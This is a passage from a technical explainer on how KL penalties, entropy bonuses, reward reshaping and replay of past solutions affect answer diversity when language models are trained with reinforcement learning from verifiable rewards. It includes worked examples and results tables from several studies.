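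A program cannot sum the KL divergence over all possible answers, so it estimates the penalty from sampled answers. Two common estimates are −log w and w − 1 − log w, where w is an answer's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Both are correct on average if the answers are sampled from the current policy.

The gradients of these estimates can still be wrong, because many programs differentiate the estimate directly and treat the sampled answers as fixed, even though changing the policy also changes which answers it produces. The gradient of the first estimate is then zero on average, so it effectively applies no penalty. The second estimate gives the gradient of forward KL(π₀‖π) instead of KL(π‖π₀). GRPO, a widely used method, compares each answer with the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. GX-Chen and colleagues cite earlier work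 suggesting that GRPO may have used forward KL by accident.

This changes which policy is optimal. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a forward KL penalty, the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀/(Λ − reward), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The table compares the results at α = 0.2 with the unpenalised training above.

| Case | Common correct | Rare correct | Wrong | Chance that two correct answers differ |
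|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum, KL(π‖π₀) | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 18% |
| Optimum, KL(π₀‖π) | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 18% |
| No penalty, stopped at 94% accuracy | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 2% |

The accidental switch lowers accuracy without improving diversity. Sampling answers from an older version of the policy adds another error. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to weight these samples so that each form of the penalty has the correct gradient.

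### What the reference model preserves in practice

Wang and colleagues tested the penalty on a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which had to find paths through a graph of 100 nodes. They measured diversity by counting the different correct paths in 100 attempts at each problem. Without a penalty, accuracy on the training problems reached 100%, but the model ended up producing only one path per problem, and its accuracy on new problems began to fall. With a penalty, it kept producing varied paths but made more mistakes on the training problems, and a stronger penalty increased both effects.

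They conclude that the penalty helps when the reference model is already reasonably capable. If the reference model gives a correct step a low probability, the penalty keeps that step from disappearing but also from becoming common.

Kruszewski and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They trained it on 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. GRPO without a penalty was much better than the original model at solving a problem in one attempt, but the original model had overtaken it by 16 attempts. Many problems that the original model could occasionally solve became unsolvable within 256 attempts. With α = 0.1, GRPO improved less on the first attempt, but only three problems became unsolvable.

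These results measure variety indirectly, by the chance of success in many attempts. D'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark, ModeBench, whose checking program also identifies which solution the model found. It covers graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, Python programs, algebra and meal planning. They measure diversity as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions, as in the last column of the table above.

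Training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three RLVR methods in each of the five areas reduced diversity in 14 of the 15 combinations. Before training, the model could solve 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way, but after training it could do so for as few as 22.

The researchers then varied the strength of a KL penalty on a smaller version of the model. A stronger penalty preserved more diversity but lowered the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts. They compared the penalty with a method that replays earlier solutions during training. At the same level of diversity, replay solved more problems on average across three areas, but the KL penalty did better in two of them, Python and meal planning. D'Aliberti and colleagues explain that the reference model was already varied enough in those two areas. A penalty can preserve only the variety that the reference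 model has, while replay depends on what the model discovers during training.

Much larger models also concentrate on few solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, got all 1,024 answers right on harder graph-colouring problems, but two answers to the same problem were identical 95% of the time. In Python, 512 attempts at a problem produced between one and four of several hundred solutions. These tests cannot show which part of the models' training caused this.

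### Entropy bonuses with large vocabularies

An entropy bonus, which corresponds to a uniform prior over tokens, is difficult to use with language models. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and an answer has 1,000. At each position ten tokens are acceptable, and the answer earns a reward of 1 only if every token is acceptable. Random text has an entropy of 11,513 nats, while acceptable text has at most 2,303. The difference is 9,210 nats, so when α exceeds 1/9,210 (about 0.00011), the optimal policy writes almost only random text.

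Below this temperature, using all ten acceptable tokens equally instead of always choosing the same one earns a bonus of at most 0.00025 per token. This is a weak signal compared with a reward that jumps between 0 and 1 between answers.

A reference model avoids most of this problem because it already makes unacceptable tokens unlikely. If it gives them a total probability of 1% at each position, a policy that writes only acceptable tokens diverges from it by about 10 nats over the whole answer. This raises the threshold for α by a factor of roughly 900, to about 0.1.

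Designers can also change the entropy bonus itself. A clamped bonus measures entropy only over the tokens that the model already gives most of the probability, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Random tokens outside this set add nothing to the bonus. A trust-region version limits the bonus to tokens that are plausible under the model. Neither version distinguishes a new solution from the same solution in different words, because choosing among ten interchangeable words adds as much entropy as choosing among ten different ideas.

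Another approach is to weaken the updates that reduce entropy most. Suppose a small update multiplies each token's probability by exp(ηA) and rescales, where A is the token's advantage, or how much better than average it turned out to be. Entropy then changes by approximately

−η Cov(log π, A)

where Cov is the covariance under the policy. Entropy falls when tokens that are already likely also have high advantages, so limiting the updates for those tokens slows the fall. In their Lean experiment, Kruszewski and colleagues tested a related method that gives more credit to unlikely correct proofs. It improved success on the first attempt with little change in the number of problems solved within 256 attempts.

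### Changing the target

Designers can make two correct answers equally likely at the optimum by giving the rarer one a higher reward. In the earlier example, its reward has to rise by α log 9, or 0.44. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, applies this idea to each batch. It finds the good answer most likely under the reference model and raises the rewards of the other good answers until all the good answers are equally likely at the optimum. In the example, the optimal probabilities become 0.48, 0.48 and 0.03, so accuracy also rises slightly.

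They tested MARA on Qwen2.5-3B with a task in which both "1" and "2" were correct. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run collapsed to a single answer, usually "1", which the base model already preferred. Many MARA runs gave both answers about equally often. When the rewards are equal, the optimal policy under the KL penalty keeps the base model's preference for "1", so it cannot explain a run that settled on "2". Some of the collapse therefore probably came from training rather than from the objective.

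The benefits were smaller in more realistic tasks. On creative questions, a model trained with GRPO gave 3.96 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 4.01 for the untrained model and 4.14 and 4.62 for models trained with two versions of MARA. Both versions also scored higher than GRPO on a reward model not used in training, but neither did better on a measure of differences in meaning. In one molecule-design task, MARA found more high-scoring molecules than the standard method (6,834 compared with 6,569), but they covered fewer distinct types of structure (59 compared with 67). MARA equalises the probabilities of individual outputs, so a solution that can be written in many ways still gets more probability in total.

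Dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome has a similar purpose. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, this makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, and a KL penalty then only adjusts how far the policy moves from the reference model.

Other methods change the divergence. Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL. With a setting close to forward KL, their Lean model solved more problems within 256 attempts than with any other method they tested, and still beat the original model on the first attempt. *Beyond Mode Collapse* also proposes an approximation to forward KL.

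These methods minimise a divergence from a target that already includes the reward. By contrast, adding a forward KL penalty to the reward keeps the 9:1 ratio in the example. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that forward KL, reverse KL and a symmetric alternative all fail to prevent collapse when designers use them as penalties.

### Replaying different solutions

The replay method of d'Aliberti and colleagues keeps one example of each correct solution the model has found, up to 16 per problem. Alongside ordinary RLVR, it trains the model to make all the stored examples for a problem more likely, with equal weight. A solution the model found only once therefore gets as much weight in replay as one it finds often, and training can reinforce it even when it no longer appears in new samples.

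The researchers added replay to two RLVR methods, Dr. GRPO (a variant of GRPO) and MaxRL (which gives correct answers more weight when they are rare). They trained Qwen2.5-3B in all five areas, with five random seeds. The table shows the average changes.

| Base method | Change in the chance of solving a problem in eight attempts | Change in the chance that two correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|
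| Dr. GRPO | +28 percentage points | +13 percentage points |
| MaxRL | +15 percentage points | +9 percentage points |

Part of the gain comes from replaying solutions with equal weight. When the researchers replayed them in proportion to how often the model had found them, the smallest model found about 0.6 fewer solutions per graph-colouring problem. Replay also did better on average than eight other methods, including one that could give rare solutions extra reward only when they appeared in new samples.

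The experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model had only one run per area, and the results varied widely. In algebra, MaxRL without replay stopped producing correct answers, while the version with replay solved 74% of the problems within eight attempts, though its correct answers were almost always the same. In meal planning, the original model already solved 88% of the problems, and both versions did worse after training, at 76% and 78%.

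Replay requires an extra training update for each batch and a reliable rule for deciding when two answers count as different solutions. ModeBench provides such a rule, but most open-ended writing doesn't have one.
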